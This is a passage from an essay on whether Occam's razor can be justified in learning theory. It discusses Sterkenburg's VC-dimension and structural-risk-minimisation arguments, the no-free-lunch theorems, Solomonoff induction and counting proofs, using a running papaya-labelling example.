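Sterkenburg accepts most of the objection and builds a different argument on it, in a paper subtitled "the core argument" that circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Sterkenburg treats simplicity as a property of a whole hypothesis class, not of any single rule, and measures it by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

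The 14 one-question rules have VC dimension 3. There are three papayas for which the answer to question 1 is always no, the answer to question 2 is yes only for the first, the answer to question 3 is yes only for the second, and the answer to question 4 is yes only for the third. These four questions and their opposites produce all eight ways of labelling the three papayas. Four papayas can be labelled in 16 ways, so 14 rules are too few to produce every labelling. The class of all 2^128 rules has VC dimension 128, since it can label all 128 possible papayas in every possible way.

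The 14 random tables cannot have a VC dimension above 3 either, and Herrmann's 256 most complex rules cannot have one above 8, so both classes are simple by this measure. Sterkenburg argues that the measure captures a natural idea of complexity, namely how many different patterns a class can fit. It also doesn't depend on the language used to describe the rules. If we replace question 1 with "do the answers to questions 1 and 7 differ?", the two rules that read question 1 need new descriptions, but all 14 rules still label the same papayas tasty, and the dimension of the class is still 3.

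VC dimension can conflict with other ideas of simplicity. For example, the class of rules that label a point x on a line according to whether the sine of αx is positive has only one parameter, α. Yet its VC dimension is infinite, because for any n, these rules can label some set of n points in every possible way. Domingos cited this as a reason not to equate VC dimension with complexity. Vladimir Vapnik, the V in VC, took Occam's razor to be advice about the number of parameters, and because of such cases wrote that it "perhaps should be discarded". Sterkenburg replies that a class able to fit almost anything is very complex, however briefly one can describe it.

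The measure matters because of what Sterkenburg calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. A learner can have a PAC guarantee for a class if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. The labels may be noisy here, and the benchmark is the best rule in the class, which need not be perfect. The learner can get the guarantee by choosing the rule with the lowest training error, a method known as empirical risk minimisation. The number of examples it needs is proportional to

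(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the VC dimension. At δ = 0.05, this quantity is about 22 times as large for the class of all rules as for the 14 one-question rules.

Sterkenburg uses this theorem to argue for simplicity as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple. The theorem shows that a learner can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule in its class only if the class has finite VC dimension, and that the guarantee is stronger when the dimension is lower. So a learner who wants this guarantee has a reason to express what it already knows about the problem in as simple a class as that knowledge allows.

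The last clause, about what the learner already knows, is essential. If only simplicity mattered, the best class would contain a single rule and there would be nothing to learn. The guarantee is also relative to the best rule in the class, which may be poor. Suppose a papaya is tasty exactly when its answers to questions 1 and 7 differ, and all papayas are equally likely. Each of the 14 one-question rules then has a true error of one half. A newcomer who uses that class will come close to its best rule, as the theorem guarantees, but will still be right only about half the time.

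Sterkenburg therefore splits a chosen rule's true error into two parts. Approximation error is the true error of the best rule in the class, and estimation error is how much worse the chosen rule does. The core argument concerns only estimation error. Keeping approximation error low depends on the learner's knowledge, which is often too weak to pick out a small class with low approximation error.

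### Trading fit against simplicity

The 2026 paper, in which Sterkenburg extends the argument, deals with learners who know too little to commit themselves to one small class. Such a learner can line up several classes and let the data help to choose among them. Vapnik's method for doing so is structural risk minimisation. Before seeing the sample, the learner gives each class a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It then chooses the rule for which the sum of training error and a penalty is smallest. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

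√((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m).

The weights divide δ among the classes just as codeword lengths divide it among rules in the Occam bound. If every class contains a single rule, all the classes have the same VC dimension, so only the weights distinguish one rule from another. This gives a version of the Occam bound that allows training errors.

Suppose the newcomer uses three nested classes, each with weight 1/3: the 14 one-question rules, the 2,187 rules that require certain answers, and all 2^128 rules. Finite classes have a simple exact penalty, in which the logarithm of the number of rules replaces d and 2m replaces m. With 64 papayas the penalties are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.85. If the best rules in the three classes mislabel 6, 2 and 0 of the 64, adding the training error rates to the penalties gives 0.32, 0.33 and 0.85. The newcomer should choose the one-question rule, although it fits worst.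 If the first two rules keep the same training error rates as the sample grows, the newcomer should switch to the second at about 90 papayas.

Sterkenburg draws from this the norm "trade fit for simplicity", and again supports it with a means-ends argument. The argument is that anyone who uses a very rich class and still wants a guarantee about what training error indicates has to make some such trade. Sterkenburg proves part of this claim. For a class of infinite VC dimension, minimising training error alone cannot give even a weaker guarantee in which the sample size may depend on the rule the learner is competing with. Structural risk minimisation can, as long as the class divides into a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension. Another method might get the same guarantee without an explicit trade, and Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation, which repeatedly tests rules on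 data held back from training, as a candidate.

The norm also doesn't explain why today's neural networks often predict well, even though training selects them from extremely rich classes with no explicit penalty for complexity. Sterkenburg leaves this for later work.

### Does the argument beg the question?

In structural risk minimisation, the learner chooses which classes to use and how to weight them, and its guarantee is better when a good rule lies in a class with a small penalty. This looks circular, because preferring simplicity seems to help only if we assume that the truth is simple in the sense we chose. Kelly dismissed the textbook defences of a simplicity bias as "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". The philosopher John Norton argues that every inference gets its justification from background facts about its subject, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for those facts.

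Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, formalize the worry. They compare two families of models, one with a lower VC dimension than the other. In a "simple world", a member of the simpler family generates the data, and in a "complex world" a member of the more complex family does. They then ask how many examples a learner needs before it will choose a model from the correct family with a given probability. Penalizing complexity reduces this number in the simple world and increases it in the complex one. They conclude that a preference for simplicity can provably slow learning.

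The three-class example shows the same effect. If the rule that mislabels 2 of 64 papayas is the right one, a newcomer who uses the penalty needs about 26 more papayas before choosing it. But if the rule fits better only by luck, the penalty prevents a mistake.

Sterkenburg thinks "provably" goes too far, because Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compare upper limits on the number of examples needed, and a higher upper limit does not prove slower learning in any particular case. They also aim to find the correct family, which is different from predicting well. Sterkenburg still accepts the general point that an ordering of classes can suit a problem well or badly.

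Structural risk minimisation approaches the best possible error as the sample grows without limit, whether or not the truth is simple. Sterkenburg does not rely on this to answer the charge of circularity, because the guarantee is so weak. When the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even a learner that memorises its sample and gives every other input the same label also approaches the best possible error.

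The 2026 answer compares gains with losses at a given sample size. Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. A learner that ignores the ordering and minimises training error over the largest class has an error term proportional to the square root of 100 + ln(1/δ). If the learner uses the ordering, the error term depends on the smallest class that contains the best rule. The term is 44% smaller if that is class 25, and only 2% larger in the worst case, class 100. It is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes. The learner therefore has much more to gain than to lose from using the ordering, and it need not assume that a small class contains the best rule.

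A small loss doesn't help if the guarantee was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg therefore adds that the learner can usually tell whether this has happened. If the method picks a rule from an early class and its training error is low, the rule is probably good, because the penalty for that class is small. If the training error is high, the rule is probably bad and the learner should try other classes. If the method picks a rule from a late class, that indicates that the ordering did not suit the problem. In the example where papayas are tasty when answers 1 and 7 differ, the one-question rules would all mislabel about half the sample, so the newcomer would know not to trust them.

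This is a good answer to the objection as stated, because it shows that a learner with a very rich class benefits from fixing some ordering in advance and penalising the later classes, whatever the truth is. But it does not show that the ordering should start with the rules people ordinarily call simple. A newcomer who put the 14 random tables first would get the same guarantee with the same penalty, and would also notice when the tables failed.

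Over many problems, the value of an ordering depends on how often the best rule comes early in it. Suppose the best rule first appears in class 25 in some problems and in class 100 in the rest. The ordering then lowers the average error term if more than about one problem in twenty is of the first kind. A learner can fall short of even that low threshold. If a learner's problems were spread evenly over all 2^128 papaya rules, a list of 14 rules would contain the right one in only 14 of every 2^128 problems, whichever rules were on it.

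## Averaging over every possible problem

If a newcomer's problems are spread evenly over all 2^128 papaya rules, every learning method does, on average, equally well on inputs outside the sample, so longer lists and cleverer methods don't help. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert, who proved the best-known ones, credits the phrase to David Haussler, one of the four people who proved the Occam bound in 1987.

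### The proof with seven questions

Suppose each of the 2^128 rules is equally likely to be right, and the newcomer learns the labels of 64 different inputs. The rules that fit those labels remain equally likely, and they split evenly on every unseen input. Any prediction for an unseen input therefore has a one-half chance of being wrong, so the expected number of mistakes on the 64 unseen inputs is 32.

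The proof doesn't depend on how the newcomer makes the predictions, whether by the simplest rule that fits, the most complicated rule that fits, or a coin toss. The spread of results is also the same, because whatever 64 labels the newcomer predicts, exactly one remaining rule agrees with all of them, 64 rules disagree with one, 2,016 disagree with two, and so on up to the single rule that disagrees with all 64.

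More data doesn't help. If the newcomer knows 127 labels and every one matches the answer to question 1, the chance that the last label also matches is still one half. Making all rules equally likely is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each of the 128 labels, and earlier tosses don't help predict the next one.

### What Wolpert and Schaffer proved

Wolpert came to this result from an earlier attempt to explain why the razor works. *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing* (Wolpert, 1990) treats the razor as the claim that, of two explanations that fit the data, the simpler one gives better guesses on average. The right rule stays fixed, and the average runs over all samples of a given size, all inputs outside the sample, and pairs of explanations that differ in simplicity.

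Wolpert distrusted the usual measures of simplicity, such as the number of adjustable parameters, because one can always pack several numbers into one. The 1990 paper instead counts how many of the learning program's settings that fit the sample make each guess, and treats the most common guess as the simplest. With yes/no labels, this guess can be wrong only if at least half of the fitting settings are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice their average error rate. It therefore beats a coin toss once that average falls below one quarter.

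Wolpert used the term "convergent guessing" for the property that a program's average error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Anyone who believes that a program has this property must accept this version of the razor for large samples. Wolpert conceded that it might be impossible to prove either the property or this version of the razor from first principles, because the usefulness of both depends on the problems we are likely to meet. If the program has one setting for each of the 2^128 papaya rules, the settings that fit the sample split evenly on every unseen input, so no guess is the simplest and the average error stays at one half however large the sample.

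Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, showed that a learner that is more accurate than guessing in some learning situations must be less accurate than guessing by an equal total amount in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared pairs of learners. For any two learners A and B, there are, loosely speaking, as many right rules for which A has the lower expected error as for which B does. Wolpert gives the example that cross-validation, averaged over all possible problems, does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner that does worst on the held-back data.

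Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain what the theorems average over. The inputs can follow any probability distribution. The labels may be noisy, so each input has its own probability of being "tasty", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the others. Averaged over all such assignments and all samples, every learner has an expected error of exactly one half on inputs outside the sample.

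Wolpert and Schaffer measure error only on inputs outside the training set. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995), in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*, explain that a learner can lower its ordinary true error just by memorising its sample. They add that in some work, such as predicting protein structures for drug design, people care only about new cases. The choice of measure matters for the papayas. If all 128 inputs are equally likely, a newcomer who remembers 64 labels and guesses the rest has an average true error of one quarter, while one who ignores the sample has one half. With many more possible inputs, the difference nearly disappears. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a bound for equally likely inputs described by yes/no questions. With 40 questions and fewer than a million examples, it implies that true error and off-training-set error differ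 on average by less than about a millionth.

The tie also depends on scoring every mistake as 1. Wolpert (1995) noted that with other measures, such as squared error, some learners are better than others even without any assumption about the problem. If the newcomer may answer with a number between 0 and 1, always answering one half gives a squared error of 0.25 on each unseen papaya, while always answering 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average.

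Two learners can have the same average error over all rules even if one wins under far more rules than the other. Suppose a copier and a contrarian behave identically unless all 64 labels in a random sample match the answer to question 1. In that case, the copier predicts that the match will continue, and the contrarian predicts the opposite for every unseen input. If "copy the answer to question 1" is the right rule, the copier makes no mistakes and the contrarian makes 64. The copier does better under fewer than one rule in 100 million, though under some of these it wins by a wide margin. The contrarian does better under slightly more than half of all rules, but always by less than one mistake in a trillion predictions, because such a sample is so rare under those rules. Averaged uniformly over all rules, the differences cancel exactly.

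### Why the Occam bound is still true

The Occam bound holds for every source of i.i.d. examples, so it also holds on average over all of them. Learning is impossible under that average, which is consistent with the bound because a short rule then hardly ever fits the examples.

A given rule has a chance of about 2^(−50) of matching the coin-toss labels of the 50 or so different inputs in a random sample. At most 2^20 rules have descriptions of 20 bits or less, so one of them fits in no more than about one problem in a billion. At δ = 0.05, the limit on a rule's error is below one half only if its description has at most 41 bits, and a rule that short fits in at most one problem in 512. In nearly every problem, then, only long rules fit, and their limits are no better than a coin toss. When a short rule does fit, the fit is almost certainly a fluke. The bound still holds, because δ allows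 for such flukes, but it is of no use here.

The same reasoning explains why, as Wolpert showed, a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together justify concluding that error off the training set is probably small. With the 51 rules fixed in advance, most fits were flukes when only 10 problems in 1,000 were genuine, and under the uniform average essentially no problems are genuine.

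Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through a harder-looking case. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the lowest training error from a class of K rules, has an expected true error within

√(ln K / 2m)

of the best rule in the class. By the same proof, a learner that picks the rule with the *highest* training error ends up within that distance of the worst rule. These guarantees hold under any average over problems, including the uniform one, yet the no-free-lunch theorem gives both learners an error of one half on unseen inputs.

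Both results can be true because, under the uniform average, the best and worst rules in a class hardly differ in true error. If coin tosses label all 128 papaya inputs, the best of the 14 one-question rules has a true error of about 0.42 on average, and the worst about 0.58. With 40 questions instead of seven, there are 80 such rules, and the true errors of the best and worst are typically within about a millionth of one half. Each learner gets as close to its target as the guarantee requires, but neither target predicts much better than guessing.

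### Learners that take a model as well as data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems do contain a sound lesson, which is that for every learner that takes only data, there is a problem on which it does badly and another such learner does well. This lesson doesn't require a uniform average. In the papaya example, a learner that averages 32 mistakes over all the rules must make at least 32 under some particular rule. A learner that ignores the data and always gives that rule makes no mistakes on that problem.

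Their paper also describes a version for true error, from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Under the uniform average, a newcomer who has tasted 64 random papayas has a true error of at least 0.30, because about 78 of the 128 inputs remain unseen and half the predictions about them are wrong. At least one rule must therefore give an expected error at least that high.

So a learner that takes only data has a built-in inductive bias, and one can always ask what justifies it. But many standard methods also need a model, which the user supplies to express assumptions about the problem, and they produce no output without one. For empirical risk minimisation the model is a hypothesis class, and for cross-validation it is a list of learners to choose from.

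A method of this kind can be good relative to whichever model the user supplies. Suppose the newcomer supplies the 14 one-question rules, and the best of them has a true error of 0.1. Its opposite is also on the list and has a true error of 0.9. With 64 papayas, empirical risk minimisation is guaranteed an expected true error of at most 0.24, while the learner that maximises training error is guaranteed one of at least 0.76. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In a simplified form that trains k learners on half of m examples and tests them on the other half, its expected error is within √(ln k / m) of the best learner's. With 20 learners and 1,000 examples, that margin is 0.055. Anti-cross-validation has an expected error close to the worst learner's instead.

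Wolpert is still right that the perverse method wins in some problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that if the sample is large enough for the guarantees to be informative, and the two kinds of error are nearly equal, even the best rule in the class is barely better than guessing in those problems. A user with any reason to think that the class contains a useful rule therefore has a reason to prefer the standard method.

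The distinction also applies to Occam's razor, which needs a code as well as data. The Occam bound holds for every code, so it is a guarantee for the method. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to the razor together with one particular code, and shows that this combination cannot succeed on every problem. Sterkenburg says elsewhere that a method can be justified relative to a model, but no model is justified absolutely.

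This answer moves the difficulty to the choice of model, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. The newcomer may have good grounds for thinking that one question settles the matter, but those grounds come from earlier inferences that also rest on assumptions. Tracing them back leads to the problem of induction. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that any argument from past experience that the future will resemble the past already assumes that it will. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that some methods don't separate cleanly into two inputs. Their main example is neural networks, where the training procedure itself steers towards particular rules within an enormous class.

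### Does the uniform average deserve any weight?

Wolpert accepted that some learners do better than others in practice. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, his 1996 paper attributes their success to real problems not being uniformly distributed. His claim is about what anyone can justify without assumptions. Someone who replies that real problems are unevenly distributed has to show that the unevenness favours their own learner, since it could just as well favour a rival. Wolpert also averaged over all possible ways of weighting problems, found that learners still tied on average, and concluded that the uniform weighting is a typical case.

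Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but say that its way of adding up performance is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". If some problems are more likely than others, the law holds only when the weighting has certain symmetries, and they see no reason to expect such symmetries in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that after a thousand years of blue skies, the uniform assumption makes a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. They prefer an average that gives more weight to problems with short programs.

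Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging over weightings only repeats the assumption of uniformity one level higher, because that average has to be uniform too. They also question what the probability of a learning problem means. If it is a degree of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating a uniform distribution as the neutral choice. If it is a physical chance, Wolpert gives no good reason to think that such a chance determines which problems arise, let alone that it is uniform. Finally, they fault critics who reply that our world is regular. That may be true, and evidence about the problems people actually meet bears on it, but these critics accept a burden of proof that belongs to Wolpert, who made the assumption.

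The critics have the stronger argument. The uniform average amounts to complete certainty that nothing seen so far is evidence about anything else, though it looks like ignorance. Even a tiny doubt about it can change the result. Suppose the newcomer assigns a probability of one in a billion to the problem following one of the 14 one-question rules, split equally among them, and the remaining probability to the uniform average. If the first 64 different inputs all match the answer to question 1, the odds are more than a billion to one that "copy the answer to question 1" is the right rule.

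Wolpert's point about rivals still applies to the probability the newcomer held back. The newcomer could have reserved it for the contrary rule, which copies the answer on those 64 inputs and reverses it everywhere else. The same 64 labels would then have made the newcomer just as confident of the opposite predictions.

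## Weighting problems by program length

A newcomer who reserves a little probability for regular rules still has to decide which rules count as regular. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer based on the length of computer programs. Every rule that a program can compute gets some probability, and rules with shorter programs get more. Solomonoff saw this as a contribution to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for a purely logical measure of how far past observations support a prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff succeeded in formalising the best possible inductive inference. If they are right, the newcomer could use the same weighting for every learning problem, without knowing anything about papayas.

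### Programs as descriptions

A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes such a computer print the string. Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million 1s, which the words "one million ones" describe completely, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe.

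A papaya rule's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that reads the seven answers for each papaya and prints the labels. "Copy the answer to question 1" has a very short program, say 20 bits. As with any code, most rules have no program much shorter than their list of 128 labels.

No program can calculate K for every string. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. We can only lower our estimate of K when we find a shorter program that outputs the string.

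### The prior and its error bound

Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and use the results as a program for a universal computer. A particular k-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−k). The universal prior of a string is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string, so it adds up the chances of all the programs that would print it. Long programs contribute, but each contributes less than a short one, and one 10-bit program counts as much as 1,024 programs of 20 bits.

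To predict the next bit, we compare the priors of the two possible continuations. Suppose we have seen twenty 0s, that a 10-bit program prints 0s forever, and that a 25-bit program prints twenty 0s and then only 1s. If these were the only two programs that fit the data, the odds on another 0 would be 2^15 (32,768) to 1.

We can also describe this predictor as a weighted average, which makes its error bound easy to prove. A source assigns a probability to each possible next result given the earlier ones, and it is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities. A source may be noisy, and its examples need not be independent, although the Occam bound requires independence. The predictor averages the probabilities from all computable sources, giving a weight of about 2^(−K) to a source whose shortest program has K bits.

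If the right source has weight w, the average gives any string at least w times the probability that the right source gives it, because the other sources can only add to the total. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the result that occurred, so the loss is zero if that probability was 1 and one bit if it was 1/2. The losses along a string add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole string. The average's total loss is therefore at most −log₂ w more than the right source's, which is about K bits, however long the string is.

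A limit on squared error follows. If the predictor gives a 1 the probability q where the right source gives it p, its expected log loss is higher than the source's by at least (2/ln 2)(p − q)² bits. Adding this up over all predictions gives

expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K.

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) traces the theorem to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff. If the shortest program for a source is 20 bits long, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 7, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

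If the labels follow a definite rule, the right source has zero loss, and each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the predictor's loss. A newcomer who uses this predictor on one papaya after another, and learns the right label after each guess, will therefore make at most 20 wrong guesses if the copying rule is right. If the right rule needs 128 bits, the limit is 128 wrong guesses out of 128, which guarantees nothing. Nearly all rules need about that many bits, so the bound is consistent with the tie between learners under the uniform average.

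### Drawing problems from the universal prior

Lattimore and Hutter note that the error bound limits how many mistakes happen but not when. It gives no guarantee for a newcomer who has tasted 64 papayas and must label the other 64 without further feedback. For problems of that kind, they replace the uniform average with one weighted by the universal prior, rescaled so that the weights add to 1, and ask whether some learner then does better than guessing.

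In the theorem, each input is a set of answers to n yes/no questions, so there are 2^n possible inputs. The learner has seen all but k of them, and k stays fixed as n grows. If problems are drawn from the rescaled prior, then for large enough n some learner has an expected error below one half on the k unseen inputs.

If every papaya so far was tasty, the learner in the proof predicts that the rest are tasty. Otherwise it gives all the untasted papayas the same label, whichever has the lower expected error over the remaining problems. The expected errors of the two labels add up to 1, so the lower one is at most 1/2.

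The advantage comes from the all-tasty case. "Every papaya is tasty" has a short program however many questions there are, so its prior never falls below some fixed positive number. If ten papayas remain untasted, 1,023 other rules call all the tasted ones tasty and at least one of the ten not tasty. The prior of each of these rules shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. Once their total prior is smaller than that of "every papaya is tasty", the learner does better than guessing.

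Lattimore and Hutter call this free lunch "extremely weak". The learner must have seen nearly everything, the theorem doesn't specify how many questions are enough, and the error may be only slightly below one half. The theorem also assumes that problems come from the universal prior.

Their other theorem makes no assumption about how often different problems occur. A flip of a possibly biased coin decides whether each possible input's label goes into the sample, and the learner picks the simplest rule that fits the sample. When the sampled share is small and there are many inputs, the error rate on the unseen inputs is at most roughly 2K divided by the number of sampled inputs, where K is the complexity of the right rule. The exact formula contains three constants, which they put at around 100 to 500 for a natural choice of computer.

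These constants matter a lot in small problems. With seven questions and half the papayas sampled, the formula gives no useful limit on the error rate, even with constants of 100. With 20 questions, there are about a million possible papayas. When the newcomer samples a tenth of them, the formula limits the error rate to 0.8%, assuming 20 bits for the right rule, 100 bits for the list of inputs and 500 for each constant.

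The sample also has to be scattered. Suppose the copying rule is right, but the newcomer tastes only the 64 papayas for which the answer to question 1 is no, and all of them taste bad. The simplest rule that fits is probably "no papaya is tasty", which is wrong about all the other 64. Lattimore and Hutter give a four-question version of this example. They think even the best learner is unlikely to do well on problems from the universal prior without good training data.

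### Choosing the computer

There are infinitely many universal computers, and each has its own shortest programs and so its own prior. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can imitate any other if we give it a suitable program, so switching computers changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, the length of that program.

The constant can be larger than all the data in a problem. On an ordinary computer, the copying rule might need 20 bits and the contrary rule, which reverses it on the untasted papayas, about 128. The trick that gave a favourite rule a one-bit codeword can be used to build a second universal computer, on which the contrary rule takes one bit and the copying rule 21. Both rules fit the newcomer's 64 labels, so the odds on this computer favour the contrary rule by about a million to one. To simulate the second computer, the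 ordinary one needs a program that includes the contrary rule, so the constant is about 128 bits, as long as the list of labels for every possible papaya.

Ordinary-looking computers differ by less, but small problems cannot absorb much. After 64 papayas, an extra 100 bits would push the Occam limit of even a one-bit rule above 1. (A learner who kept the same computer for many problems could spread the cost of setting it up.)

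If the source is computable, the error bound applies to the predictors of both computers, so with probability 1 their predictions approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other, as the data grow. The 2016 paper made the stronger claim that any two such predictors come to agree as the data grow. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a later chapter, qualifies this, because for every pair of predictors there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other. For two fixed computers, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as strings get longer, but for a fixed string, the difference can be arbitrarily large depending on which computers we choose.

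Solomonoff long considered the prior's dependence on the choice of machine "a serious flaw" and tried to find one objective machine. He later accepted the choice as an unavoidable and subjective piece of prior information. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a version of the prior that does not depend on the machine, and concluded that nobody can remove the dependence completely.

### The charge of circularity

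According to Sterkenburg, many writings on the subject suggest this argument for the razor: Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations. They are also reliable in essentially every case, since the source only has to be computable. Therefore a preference for simplicity is reliable.

Sterkenburg rejects the argument using a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. It states that feeding coin tosses to universal computers gives exactly the predictors that are weighted averages over computable sources (including some that a program can only approximate), with weights that a program can also approximate. Favouring simplicity therefore means the same as assuming a computable source, and the argument reduces to the claim that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable.

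The proof of the error bound doesn't use program length either. It requires only a countable list of sources, each with a positive weight. If we gave the contrary rule a weight of 1/2 and the copying rule a weight of 2^(−100), the bound would still hold. It would limit the extra loss to 1 bit if the contrary rule is right and to 100 bits if the copying rule is right.

The chapter adds that the coin need not be fair. If it lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program's probability depends on its digits as well as its length, and shorter programs no longer automatically get more weight. But if we let the universal computer vary, we get exactly the same collection of predictors as with a fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that these predictors are reliable because each gives every computable source some positive weight, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

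I find the charge convincing as a criticism of the argument, but it needs restating for a problem like the newcomer's. Every rule for 128 papayas is computable, because a program can list the rule's answer for each papaya. Assuming a computable source therefore rules nothing out, so it doesn't help the newcomer. The bound's usefulness depends entirely on the weights, and so on the choice of computer.

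Supporters of Solomonoff's prior could answer that all reasoning starts from assumptions. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the prior with the axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. This is a fair defence of making a very broad assumption, but it does not show that simplicity is why the method works.

### A predictor that no computer can run

Sterkenburg himself offers the best reply to the circularity charge, which is to claim that our methods of prediction are computable, rather than that nature is. The claim about nature is hard to support. The statistician Mark Schervish joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature does not face the limits on computing that statisticians do.

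The same proof holds if the list contains every computable method of prediction instead of every computable source. On any sequence, the weighted average loses at most −log₂ w more bits than a method with weight w. It therefore never falls more than 20 bits behind a method of weight 2^(−20), even if the labels follow no rule. Hans Reichenbach had defended induction similarly, arguing that it succeeds if any method can.

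However, this average is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963, as an objection to Carnap. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Some computable method therefore predicts this sequence perfectly, while the original predictor loses at least one bit at every step. So no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed number of bits of every other computable predictor's.

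Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoid a direct contradiction by widening the list to include sources whose programs may get stuck and never produce the next result. The wider list contains its own weighted average, which a program can approximate ever more closely from below. But a prediction is the ratio of two numbers approximated this way. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that estimates of this ratio can go up as well as down, and that nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are.

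Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the method must at some point stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, the method cannot be carried out.

A predictor's failures may be limited to complex sources, because the program that generates the troublesome sequence contains the predictor's own program. For example, a predictor that takes a million bits may fail on sources of a little over a million bits without failing on any simple one. This weaker form of universality may be enough for anyone with a finite number of problems.

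Solomonoff preferred to treat his predictor as a "gold standard" that real methods approximate, for instance by limiting how long programs may run. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this makes two common defenses of the predictor incompatible. Supporters answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of computer by replying that the predictions agree in the long run. They also reply that we can use approximations when critics object that nobody can calculate the prior. But the approximations need not agree in the long run, because each computable predictor fails on some computable sequences, and two predictors can fail on different ones. One could allow only approximations that all fail on the same sequences, but this amounts to assuming that those sequences will not occur.

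Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor if we choose the universal computer and the limits to suit that method. Advice to approximate the predictor therefore rules out no computable method until we specify the universal computer.

*General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (Leuenberger, 2025) contains a more practical reply, which is to compare the shortest programs found so far. A theory's program may have a much shorter equivalent, but most strings have none, so anyone who claims that one exists should produce it. This gives scientists a usable rule for comparing two theories, but it does not restore the error bound, which depends on giving every computable source its share of the weight.

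### Arguments from counting

Some defenders of the razor claim to need no assumption about the source, the data or the computer. *A Proof of Occam's Razor*, a blog post by a writer who uses the name Unknowns, starts from the fact that the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to at most 1. So only finitely many of them can have a probability above any given positive threshold. At most ten, for example, can have a probability of 1/10 or more. The post allows any measure of complexity that puts only finitely many hypotheses at each level, so if there are infinitely many hypotheses, their probability must tend to zero as complexity grows.

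The proof is correct, but it implies nothing about the order of the first thousand hypotheses. We could give them 99% of the probability in proportion to their place on the list, so that the thousandth is a thousand times as probable as the first, and spread the remaining 1% over the rest in ever smaller shares. The probabilities would eventually shrink as the theorem requires, but over the range we care about, the more complex hypothesis would always be more probable.

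A commenter makes the same objection using an invented quality, "flubbity". Below a complexity of one million, simpler hypotheses have more flubbity, and above that, flubbity equals complexity. The proof works equally well for flubbity, so it also supports preferring less flubby hypotheses, which are the more complex ones among those we are likely to meet. In another exchange, a commenter points out that Kolmogorov complexity leaves the same gap, because a universal computer can be built to give any finite set of strings very short programs.

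Unknowns concedes that the result is weak because the proof was meant to hold in every possible world and for every consistent assignment of probabilities. Someone can consistently give 99% to a single hypothesis of complexity one million, and any stronger result would have to exclude some of these assignments. The result is even weaker for the newcomer, since there are only 2^128 papaya rules and probabilities over a finite list don't have to decrease at all. Even the uniform average satisfies it.

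Leuenberger has a much stronger argument, which gives complex theories every apparent advantage. Fix a very large length n and consider all programs of exactly n bits that reproduce the past observations. Give each an equal vote on what happens next. Short programs have no vote at all. The theorem states that, up to a constant factor, the votes for two predictions a and b are in the ratio

2^(K(b) − K(a)),

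where K(a) is the length of the shortest program that prints the observations followed by a, and K(b) is the same for b. If the shortest program for b is 30 bits longer than the one for a, then a gets about a billion times as many votes.

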